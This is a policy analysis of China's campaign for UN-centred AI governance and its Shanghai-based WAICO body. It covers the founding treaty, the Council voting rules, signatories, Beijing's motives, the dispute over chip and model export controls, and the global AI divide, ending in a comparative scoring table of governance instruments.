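# How analysts judge China's push for UN-led AI governance

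## What has China proposed, and what role would the UN have?

The Chinese government wants the United Nations to be the main forum in which countries govern artificial intelligence. It has argued for this since 2023 through a declaration of principles, a General Assembly resolution and a thirteen-point plan. In these texts, "AI governance" covers safety rules, technical standards and the question of which countries get access to the technology at all. In July 2026 China founded its own organisation for much the same purposes, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai and is not part of the UN system.

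Analysts disagree about whether these two policies are compatible. Chinese diplomats call the UN the "main channel" of AI governance, a careful phrase that leaves room for other channels. Some analysts see WAICO as a way for China to lead, whereas within the UN it could only take part. Others see it as practical help that the UN has never organised.

### From a declaration to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing summit for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short list of principles: all states have an equal right to develop AI, suppliers should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use a technological lead to hold others back. China also declared support for talks, within the UN framework, on an international institution to govern AI, but the institution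 it later founded did not come out of UN talks.

The next step took place at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, sponsored by China, without a vote on 1 July 2024. The non-binding resolution covers capacity-building, meaning the training, infrastructure and technical help that let a country use or develop AI. The United States supported it. That March, the Assembly had adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In December 2024, China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, an informal caucus of UN member states that they co-chair.

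On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate organisation for global cooperation on AI, China Daily reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He was opening the World AI Conference (WAIC), the annual Shanghai event where China makes most of its announcements on the subject. On the same day, the government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose thirteen points include support for the UN as the main channel and for two new UN bodies on AI. China evidently saw no contradiction in endorsing the UN's process and proposing an organisation outside it within a few hours.

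Xi presented the proposal to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders on 1 November 2025. Preparations were speeding up by June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

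### The UN's own bodies, and the American refusal

On 26 August 2025, while China was canvassing for WAICO, the UN General Assembly created two bodies through Resolution 79/325 (*Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025, in its Russian text). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's capabilities, risks and effects, and report once a year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments compare approaches. It is open to all member states, companies, academics and civil society, and held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, the same month as the Shanghai signing. Neither body's remit includes military AI.

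Neither body can make rules. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has written the most detailed legal commentary on WAICO. He argues that "little of real substance" has happened at the UN on AI regulation, that the existing initiatives cannot lead to binding law, and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. He is right on the legal point, but his criticism is harsh because the bodies had barely started work when he wrote.

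The United States objects even to this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejects any attempt by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against, although it had backed China's resolution in July 2024. The American stance also makes it easier for China's diplomats to present themselves as defenders of the UN, since they can do so just by taking part.

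The UN's panel, though, only summarises research, and its meeting produces no binding text, so it is a stretch to call this centralised control. The American objection makes more sense as a refusal to let these bodies grow into regulators than as a complaint about their present powers.

### Who has signed, and is the agreement in force?

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight countries that signed after the ceremony, bringing the total to 37: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam on 31 July. However, spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to 38 founding members in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026).

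The discrepancy of one signatory may come from whether the original 29 included China. The ministry's July notice mentions Wang Yi's signature and the "representatives of 29 countries" in separate paragraphs. If the 29 did not include China, it was the thirtieth signatory and the total comes to exactly 38. But AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) suggests that China was one of the 29. It lists six countries by name, plus ten African and twelve Asian ones, which makes 28 and leaves room for China. In that case, some other state signed later. The difference matters little, but 38 is the figure to use.

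Signing the agreement does not by itself make a state a member. Chinese officials speak of "founding members". The day after the ceremony, the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a telecoms body of post-Soviet states, counted 29 "member states", including six of its own members, in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Legally, these states were signatories. Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force only once three states have ratified it.

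China was the first to ratify the agreement establishing WAICO. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, its legislature, approved ratification in a one-sentence decision, published by Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later Guo presented ratification as proof of China's commitment to "getting the organization up and running". His Chinese wording, in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), is more modest and describes a commitment to 筹建进程, the process of preparing and setting up the organisation. By the ministry's own account, then, WAICO was still being set up in early November, although Xi had announced in July that it had come into being.

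Russia followed on 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and instructing the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, as Kazakov reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Domestic approval and formal notice to other governments are separate steps, and normally only the notice counts toward a treaty's entry into force. Of the three consents this agreement needs, China's and Russia's have been given or are in progress. It is not established whether a third country had consented by early December 2026, bringing the agreement into force.

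### What WAICO is for

Article 2 of the agreement, as Magliveras sets it out, gives the organisation four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way, so that it is available to all;
- to widen international cooperation and build an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development;
- to narrow the "AI divide", the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and access to the technology;
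- to deal jointly with the risks of AI and promote AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members, presumably so that a government that needs computing capacity or a medical model can find someone who offers it. It is also to support capacity-building, joint research and an open-source ecosystem. It is to align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and help their systems work together. Beyond its own membership, it is to promote global governance and "convergence" with the process in the UN framework, and to cooperate with other international organisations.

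The listed functions are almost all forms of coordination, such as aligning, matching, sharing and promoting. None gives WAICO the power to license AI systems, inspect them or penalise anyone. Magliveras nonetheless asks what would happen if WAICO produced hard law, perhaps as binding principles and guidelines that need no new treaty. He argues that the UN could then hardly keep WAICO out of the Global Dialogue, and that the Scientific Panel, if told to draft a legal instrument, would have to build on WAICO's work. Both conditions are a long way off. The listed functions give the Council no obvious authority to bind members on how they regulate AI, and the Panel's mandate is to summarise research, so the General Assembly would have to change it before the Panel could draft a treaty. WAICO seems much more likely to gain influence through common standards and shared habits, which require no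 legal force.

The agreement creates only two organs: a Council of all members, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chairperson at its annual plenary session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and may create subsidiary bodies. Magliveras notes that the agreement does not define the chairperson's role, and he expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so.

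WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into ten contribution classes with an extra one for the least developed. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. WAICO may accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. It may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services, including to non-members. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that aligns its customers' technical standards, with the Council's judgement as the safeguard against abuse.

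Any state, including the United States, may apply to join. Article 10 sets no criteria, though the Council must approve each application. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes its contributions. Magliveras doubts that Western governments will ever be interested, "if for no other reason" than that some, such as those of the European Union, already have mandatory AI rules. This reason is weak. EU members have a binding AI Act but still belong to other organisations that work on AI, such as the OECD, so if they stay out of WAICO, the reason will be political.

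### How the Council would vote

Under Article 7 the Council decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, it can vote, and a proposal then needs two thirds of the members "present and voting". A session is valid only if at least two thirds of all members attend. A decision can therefore pass with the support of fewer than half the members.

With the original 29 members, a two-thirds quorum is 20, and a two-thirds majority of those 20 is 14. With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and the smallest possible majority is 18. With three members, the number at which the agreement enters into force, two must attend and both must agree.

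| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at bare quorum, no abstentions | Same, with one abstention | Votes needed if all members attend and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Magliveras gives slightly different figures: 13 votes for an organisation of 29, and one vote for an organisation of three. Neither is right as a general statement, because both fall short of two thirds. Thirteen out of 20 is 65 per cent, and one out of two is half.

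His numbers are correct if a member abstains. In the UN General Assembly, "present and voting" covers only members that vote yes or no, so a member that abstains counts towards the quorum but not in the majority calculation. If WAICO's Council adopts the same rule, one abstention among twenty members leaves nineteen votes, and thirteen are enough for a two-thirds majority. In a Council of three where two attend and one abstains, the other decides alone. With five abstentions among the twenty, ten votes would carry a decision for an organisation of 29.

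Thirteen members can also defeat any proposal when all 38 attend and vote, or prevent a valid session by staying away. China has one vote. The voting rule that Magliveras describes includes no veto and does not weight votes by contribution or population, so any control Beijing has over WAICO will have to come from elsewhere: the headquarters, the budget, the staff, and the gratitude or dependence of other members.

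Magliveras worries most about the early months. If only three states have ratified, he writes, WAICO becomes in effect a "bilateral arrangement", which defeats the point of an international organisation. The corrected arithmetic fits that phrase better than his own figure does, because a bilateral arrangement has two parties. The Council has to adopt financial regulations and a scale of contributions, approve new applicants and, presumably, write the rules of procedure. If it met the day after the third ratification, China and Russia could settle all of that between them, and later members would inherit the result. China has good reason not to do this, because a body that claims to speak for developing countries would look absurd if it began this way. But the agreement, as Magliveras presents it, has no rule against it and relies on restraint. He assumes that the organisers expect most signatories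 to ratify at about the same time, but by late November only China and Russia were known to have acted.

### Partner or rival of the UN?

Guterres's conduct is the best argument for seeing WAICO as a partner to the UN. He attended the signing and spoke at WAIC the next day. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), he and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand offered warm congratulations on the signing and praised China's contribution. This is the host's one-sentence summary of four guests' speeches, and it reveals little about how Guterres would divide the work between WAICO and the UN. His presence is stronger evidence, but a Secretary-General has reasons to be polite to the second-largest contributor to the UN's regular budget.

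At the same briefing, a reporter from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, asked how WAICO relates to the UN's platform for AI governance. The spokesman, Lin Jian, cited China's commitment to governance under the UN framework, the July 2024 resolution, and China's support for the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. He said China would follow the purposes of the UN Charter, but he described no reporting line to the UN and no division of labour with the Panel or the Dialogue. There is most likely no such arrangement yet, since the question was friendly and gave him an obvious chance to explain one.

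There is no real dispute that WAICO is legally outside the UN system. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, described it that way, and the ministry calls it an "independent" intergovernmental organisation. Following the purposes of the UN Charter does not change its status, because any group of states can promise to do so. A UN specialised agency, such as the Postal Union, whose contribution classes WAICO has borrowed, has a formal agreement with the UN that the General Assembly has approved. WAICO could seek a similar agreement later, but for now it answers to its own Council.

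WAICO would be outside the UN, but that does not make it a competitor. Alvin Graylin, a former technology executive who writes on relations between the United States and China in AI, thinks that those who see competition are right about China's intent, while those who see a complement to the UN are right about what WAICO would do. Article 3 gives good support to the second point. WAICO would train officials and help a health ministry find a supplier, which would take no work from the Scientific Panel, which reviews research, or the Global Dialogue, which hosts discussion. China's intent is harder to judge from the treaty, and depends on what China stands to gain.

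WAICO could also compete with the UN in substance when it aligns governance rules and technical standards. If 38 governments settle a common position in Shanghai and then bring it to the UN, the Global Dialogue becomes a place where a bloc presents its conclusions. Magliveras cites a Carnegie Endowment analysis that predicts China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions in about this way, and he ends by describing WAICO as a newcomer trying to "usurp" a role that the UN has failed to fill. Much depends on whether the members act as a bloc, and there is reason to doubt that they will. The Kazakh minister who signed in Shanghai had signed up to another grouping, the AI Opportunity Partnership, in Washington only weeks before, according to *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (Kazakhstanskaya Pravda, 2026).

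The agreement uses the word "convergence" for the relationship between WAICO and the UN. This could mean that WAICO's members bring their rules into line with what the UN's members agree, or that they agree among themselves first and ask the UN to follow. If WAICO is running by the time the Global Dialogue next meets, in New York in 2027, its members will have to start choosing between these approaches.

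## What does China stand to gain, and how do export controls enter into it?

Analysts can only infer why China wants UN-led AI governance. Most of their explanations are compatible, but they disagree on whether China shares its AI out of conviction or because it is behind and sharing helps it catch up. They had little evidence to test this against until October 2026, when the Chinese government published draft export controls on its own AI, which partly answer the question.

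### Norms and votes

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) argues that China wants other countries to govern AI as the Communist Party does at home, with state control ahead of individual liberty. Much of the evidence comes from the history of the internet. China disliked the American arrangement, in which companies and civil society help run the network, but for years it could only wall off its own part. Its companies then sold 5G networks and facial-recognition systems abroad, and governments from Iran to India began shutting down the internet or blocking content. Basu concedes that those governments acted mainly for domestic reasons, which weakens the precedent considerably.

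*China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, includes one by Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. He argues that an organisation that convenes governments, trains officials and sets technical standards gradually shapes what people regard as normal practice, even if it never issues a rule. He adds that within the UN, China prefers the intergovernmental side of the Global Digital Compact to the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and campaigners take part. That preference is the best evidence for the view that China wants to shape norms, because it has nothing to sell there.

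*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, charges more bluntly that China is exporting illiberal values and that its rules would ignore human and political rights. But it also notes that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008, revised it in 2014 and won little support. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, also calls China's record with technology-governance bodies patchy.

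None of WAICO's listed purposes or functions deals with censorship, and open-weight models are poorly suited to it because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Basu warns that a Chinese model might suppress talk of the right to protest wherever it runs, but users can retrain an open-weight model to stop doing so. Most users will not, so the defaults that Chinese developers choose could still affect many people.

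Basu also expects China to settle common positions within WAICO and then take them to the UN. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks this "standing constituency" may be worth more to China than any direct say over principles. The gain is plausible but modest, because China already had much of this support. Basu counts eighty countries and UN entities in the Group of Friends that China chairs with Zambia, compared with WAICO's 38 signatories. WAICO would add a permanent staff and a yearly meeting to agree on positions.

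### Customers, chips and an American retreat

Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the bank Natixis, reads Xi's speech in Shanghai as a commercial plan. In her comment for CEIAS, she argues that China wants open-weight models to become the global default, which would erode American companies' market share and pricing power. *China's AI competition strategy*, from the Berlin China studies institute MERICS, reports that downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have exceeded those of American ones since late 2025, and that the seven best open-weight models are all Chinese. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead on governance would lack traction without models that people want. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference.

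García Herrero doubts that much profit will follow, because developers can't charge a lasting premium for weights that anyone can run. Chinese developers are already cutting each other's margins in what they call *neijuan*, or involution. According to MERICS, the platforms that host a Chinese model abroad often keep the money it earns. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, thinks the Chinese developers are buying market share and accept that profits may come later.

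Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, thinks he can keep his advantage while releasing his models openly. Alex He reports in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* that Liang argues a rival who downloads a frontier model still needs engineering and hardware to run it cheaply, and these do not come with the download. The developer can therefore give away the weights and compete on the service.

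That works only for a developer with enough chips to serve its customers, and Chinese companies are short of them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that limited supply makes it hard to serve users and train the next model at the same time. Releasing a model openly lets other people run it on their own hardware, which reduces the number of users the developer has to serve. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to release open models, which now undercut American prices.

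A state can also value market share for reasons other than profit. *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026), a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes how universities and companies that build on Chinese models train their staff on them and then find it expensive to switch. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, adds that foreign partners supply varied data and a testing ground, which partly offsets the effects of the export controls. The lock-in is probably weaker than either paper suggests, because nobody can switch off a model that a user has already downloaded, and a commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that adopters deliberately hedge between suppliers.

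Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told The Strategist that China wants foreign models, talent, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". There is good evidence that China wants these things, but less evidence that it hopes to get them through WAICO. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin ranks what his Chinese contacts wanted from the United States. They most often asked Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. They also mentioned access to TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. WAICO cannot grant either request, but it has several members in Southeast Asia, where Chinese laboratories rent foreign chips, so goodwill there might help a little.

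The American retreat explains the timing of China's push better than its aim. Basu lists the cuts to the State Department's cyber diplomacy and the US withdrawal from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes Chinese officials and executives at a UN conference pitching open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia and Zambia, implying that China is now the more reliable partner. But Xi announced his initiative in October 2023, when the United States was still active in this field. China would probably have wanted the role even without the American retreat, which has made it easier to get.

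### The Chinese account

Chinese officials present the new organisation, WAICO, as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide", according to a report by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) on a government press conference that June. They do not deny that politics is involved. When Li Qiang first proposed WAICO, the CGTN commentator Xu (2025) called it geopolitical and more than a bureaucratic proposal.

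The fullest version of the argument treats AI as a public good. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which says that China offers Qwen and DeepSeek to everyone without geopolitical conditions. The institute argues that American open models such as Meta's Llama serve to lock users in, while the best American weights remain controlled. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Published weights fit this definition well, but they run on chips, which do not fit it at all and are in short supply in most developing countries.

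Scholars at Tsinghua University make a more careful case. According to Vaknin, their study of AI governance finds WAICO distinctive because it puts development first and sets no conditions on members' political systems. They also stress that WAICO's budget and working methods had not yet been worked out. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a Tsinghua podcast with Yao Xu of Fudan University as a guest, emphasises the stronger voice that WAICO would give developing countries in global AI governance.

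Governments want help building AI capacity. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its Geneva meeting, and Graylin reports that governments put capacity-building first, while most non-government groups put safety first. Xi has promised 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for thirty countries. China is therefore offering something governments want, but it would also do this if its aim were commercial, so the offers don't show its motive.

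### What would tell the motives apart

Most of these accounts are compatible. For example, a government that puts a Chinese model in its schools may improve those schools, and it may also buy Chinese cloud services, adopt the standards that come with them and have a reason to vote with Beijing.

The relative weight of these explanations should become clearer once WAICO starts work. If a health ministry uses the organisation's matching platform to look for a medical model and receives only Chinese offers, that would support García Herrero's commercial reading, while offers from Indian or French developers would count against it. If the norms account is right, training courses and standards will cover the control of content as well as data formats. If China is building a bloc, members should begin to sponsor UN texts that they would not have sponsored before, and the New York session of the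 Global Dialogue in 2027 is an early chance to check. Gao's account would be best supported if China offered Washington concessions over WAICO in return for chips.

The harder disagreement is about how long China's openness will last. Kristy Loke, who contributed to Graylin and colleagues' reports, calls it a long-term orientation. She traces it to 2018, when American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE persuaded Chinese leaders to build core technologies at home while keeping their links to foreign innovation. Alex He, a senior fellow at the Canadian institute CIGI, thinks openness suits a country that is catching up, and that China would have more reason to protect its models once it had caught up. Both views explain the record up to mid-2026 equally well. They differ on what China will do with technology that others would like to copy, which is a question about export controls.

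### The quarrel over export controls

Since the Biden administration, the United States has limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Xi told the Shanghai conference that he opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Days later, China submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on cyber security. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the submission opposes technological monopolies and forcing countries to take sides. The reasoning is that if a few states decide who may buy the best chips, they also decide who can build the best AI, and all other countries have to buy it from them.

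The WAICO agreement aims for an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development, which bears on the dispute over export controls. American chip rules discriminate by design, since a buyer in China faces limits that a buyer in Japan does not. Members can cite the clause against such rules, but it gives them little else, because the United States has not signed the agreement and the clause states an aim without prohibiting anything. The clause could embarrass China sooner than the United States if a member were unable to get a Chinese model that its neighbour had.

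Critics object to hearing this complaint from Beijing. The Strategist calls it "particularly rich" because China has itself turned trade, data and access to rare earths into matters of security. Chinese scholars reply that Washington started it. According to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on 29 September 2025 to any company in which firms on its restricted lists together hold at least half the shares, and China's commerce ministry issued several announcements of its own ten days later. This sequence helps show who escalated that autumn, but it does not support the claim that such controls are wrong in principle, because a government that believed that would not have had its own ready to use.

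### What the chip controls cost Chinese laboratories

Graylin found that the main grievance at WAIC 2026 was export controls, not tariffs. AI developers in China told him that Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. Companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia's much newer Blackwell-class hardware, which they access through partners outside China. They also spend engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips, and some said that chip scarcity leaves less for safety testing.

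At home, Chinese companies have adapted mainly by using more chips. Huawei showed a system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, that links up to 8,192 of its processors so that they work almost as one computer. This helps with training but does much less to lower the cost of answering each query. Paul Triolo, Graylin's colleague, expects state-backed clouds and telecoms operators to be the system's first users, and independent laboratories to keep using Nvidia chips for their flagship models as long as they can get them. The developer Zhipu has already trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips.

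Supporters of the controls say the policy was meant to cause the lag and the extra engineering. They cite projections in Congress that China will not match Nvidia's H200, a slightly improved H100, until 2028. A commentary in Lawfare recommends tightening the chip rules further while drawing Chinese regulators into talks on models that can hack. Opponents answer that the controls should have prevented China from adapting by training models abroad, linking weaker chips and writing more efficient software, and that these adaptations will last even if a later administration drops the controls. Graylin takes a middle position, saying that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly" and that further tightening would achieve less and do more damage to trust and American sales.

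His evidence comes mostly from conversations with people who want the controls lifted and so have an interest in calling them futile. Their admissions about Huawei's chips are more credible because they go against that interest. His case against further tightening is less convincing. He is right that efficient software and large clusters will outlast the controls, but he also says the best Chinese models depend on rented foreign hardware, and Washington could try to cut off that access. It is less clear that it should, because that would mean policing data centres in countries with which both the United States and China want good relations.

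### Limits on the models themselves

On 12 June 2026 the US government moved to block people living outside the United States from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. Tao and Sun, citing Reuters, write that Anthropic abruptly suspended both models for everyone and that European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, writes that the halt lasted two weeks before the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5. Both models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare that calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice.

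This came five weeks before the WAICO signing and gave China a better example for its argument about monopoly than any chip rule, because it affected America's allies as well as its rivals. A hospital in Nairobi or Lyon that had built on a downloaded Chinese model would have lost nothing.

In July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Laboratory heads told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop releasing their models' weights. He suggested that they might not have been told, that the government might be divided, or that the plan might be narrower than reported.

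The draft of 16 October points to the narrower plan. It revises China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, and adds forty entries, of which 23 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) between them give the main terms:

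| Treatment | AI technology or activity |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure |
| Export restricted | Designs for stacked AI chips; some information-processing and voiceprint-recognition technology |
| Simplified licensing | Exports of open-source technology; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
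| Outside the controls | Use through apps, websites, online software services or APIs (connections through which other programs call a model); technology already public through open-source release or academic papers |

The controls therefore don't affect models that people have already downloaded, but it is less clear how they apply to future ones. If published technology is exempt but open-source exports need a simplified licence, the control presumably applies before publication, when a company decides to release a model that contains restricted technology. The government would then have a say over each such release, but not over what happens afterwards. This fits columnist Catherine Thorbecke's judgement in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not shutting off the outflow now but is making clear that it can. *AI Safety in China* (2026),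 a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, headlined its brief on the rules "not the end of open weight".

The commerce ministry says that the controls are partly meant to stop misuse, including AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself. In July a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* had found it unclear whether talk of such limits came from worry about safety or about leaking know-how. The draft reflects both concerns, but it also covers chip designs, solar cells and gene therapies, which have little to do with malicious software. Their inclusion suggests that protecting industry is an important aim. Cui, defending the draft in Global Times, said that it would keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technology. An unnamed solar executive described the approach as opening up mature technologies while safeguarding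 advanced ones, a rationale that an American official could also use to defend the chip controls.

China has a reply to the charge of hypocrisy. The ministry says the catalogue targets no particular country, so on paper it is non-discriminatory, unlike the American rules, although officials can still favour friendly countries when granting licences. The ministry also opened the draft to public comment and left existing services alone, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access overnight.

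The draft supports Alex He's view over Loke's. China began to guard its best AI as soon as it had some that others might want to copy, though it has guarded little so far. The exemptions also make commercial sense. Use through an API, which the draft does not restrict, earns money for the Chinese developer, while downloaded weights often earn it for someone else. If developers move their best models to paid access, García Herrero's worry about profits would be less pressing, but foreign users would again depend on a service that a government can cut off. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The effect of the rules now depends largely on how the final text defines the large models that need a licence, and whether that definition covers the successor to Kimi K3.

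## Do developing countries support the plan, and would it narrow the AI divide?

China's appeal to developing countries rests on its promise to narrow the AI divide. At the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke on "Bridging AI Divides" and asked governments to focus on capacity-building. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), he also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without pressure to take sides. That definition let Jia bring the argument over export controls into a discussion of development.

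### How wide is the gap?

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), by Yao Xu's team at Fudan University, gives the most detailed Chinese account of the AI divide. It describes six divides: in computing, data, algorithms, tokens, applications, and the wider ecosystem of electricity, internet access and skilled people. In November 2025, North America, Europe and Asia had 484 of the 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list. The list is a crude guide to AI capacity because owners enter their machines voluntarily, but the imbalance is large. In 2024, American institutions released 40 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions three. About 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27 per cent in low-income countries.

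The "token divide" is less familiar. Developers usually charge for a language model by the token, a fragment of text. A common English word is often a single token, but a word in Swahili, Thai or Amharic may break into several, because the system that splits text was trained on few examples of those languages. The user pays several times as much to say the same thing. Yao's team presents this as a fault of Western services, but a Chinese model trained mainly on Chinese and English text would presumably have it too. Chinese developers charge less per token, but if a sentence takes three times as many tokens as it would in English, a user paying a third of the price per token still pays as much as an English speaker using the more expensive service.

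Scholars with no stake in WAICO describe much the same gaps. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, add that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and that an estimated 70 per cent of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten. Much of the divide therefore begins with poor basic education, well before access to chips matters, and no AI organisation will close that part of it.

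The figures show that the divide exists, but they don't fit well with the picture of a rich North and a poor South for which China speaks. Okolo and Raji put China's share of AI patents at 69.7 per cent, against 14.2 per cent for the United States, and they name Baidu alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies whose choices become standards for everyone else. In model development, the divide is between these two countries and the rest of the world, including Europe.

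### A map with an almost empty corner

In June 2026, before the WAICO agreement existed, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) estimated where the new body would stand among existing ones. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth works at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They chose fifteen prominent instruments and institutions and scored each from its public texts.

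They gave every text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and combined five of those scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also scored breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. They scored formalisation by giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

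| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | Region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
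| ASEAN guide | Region | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
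| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

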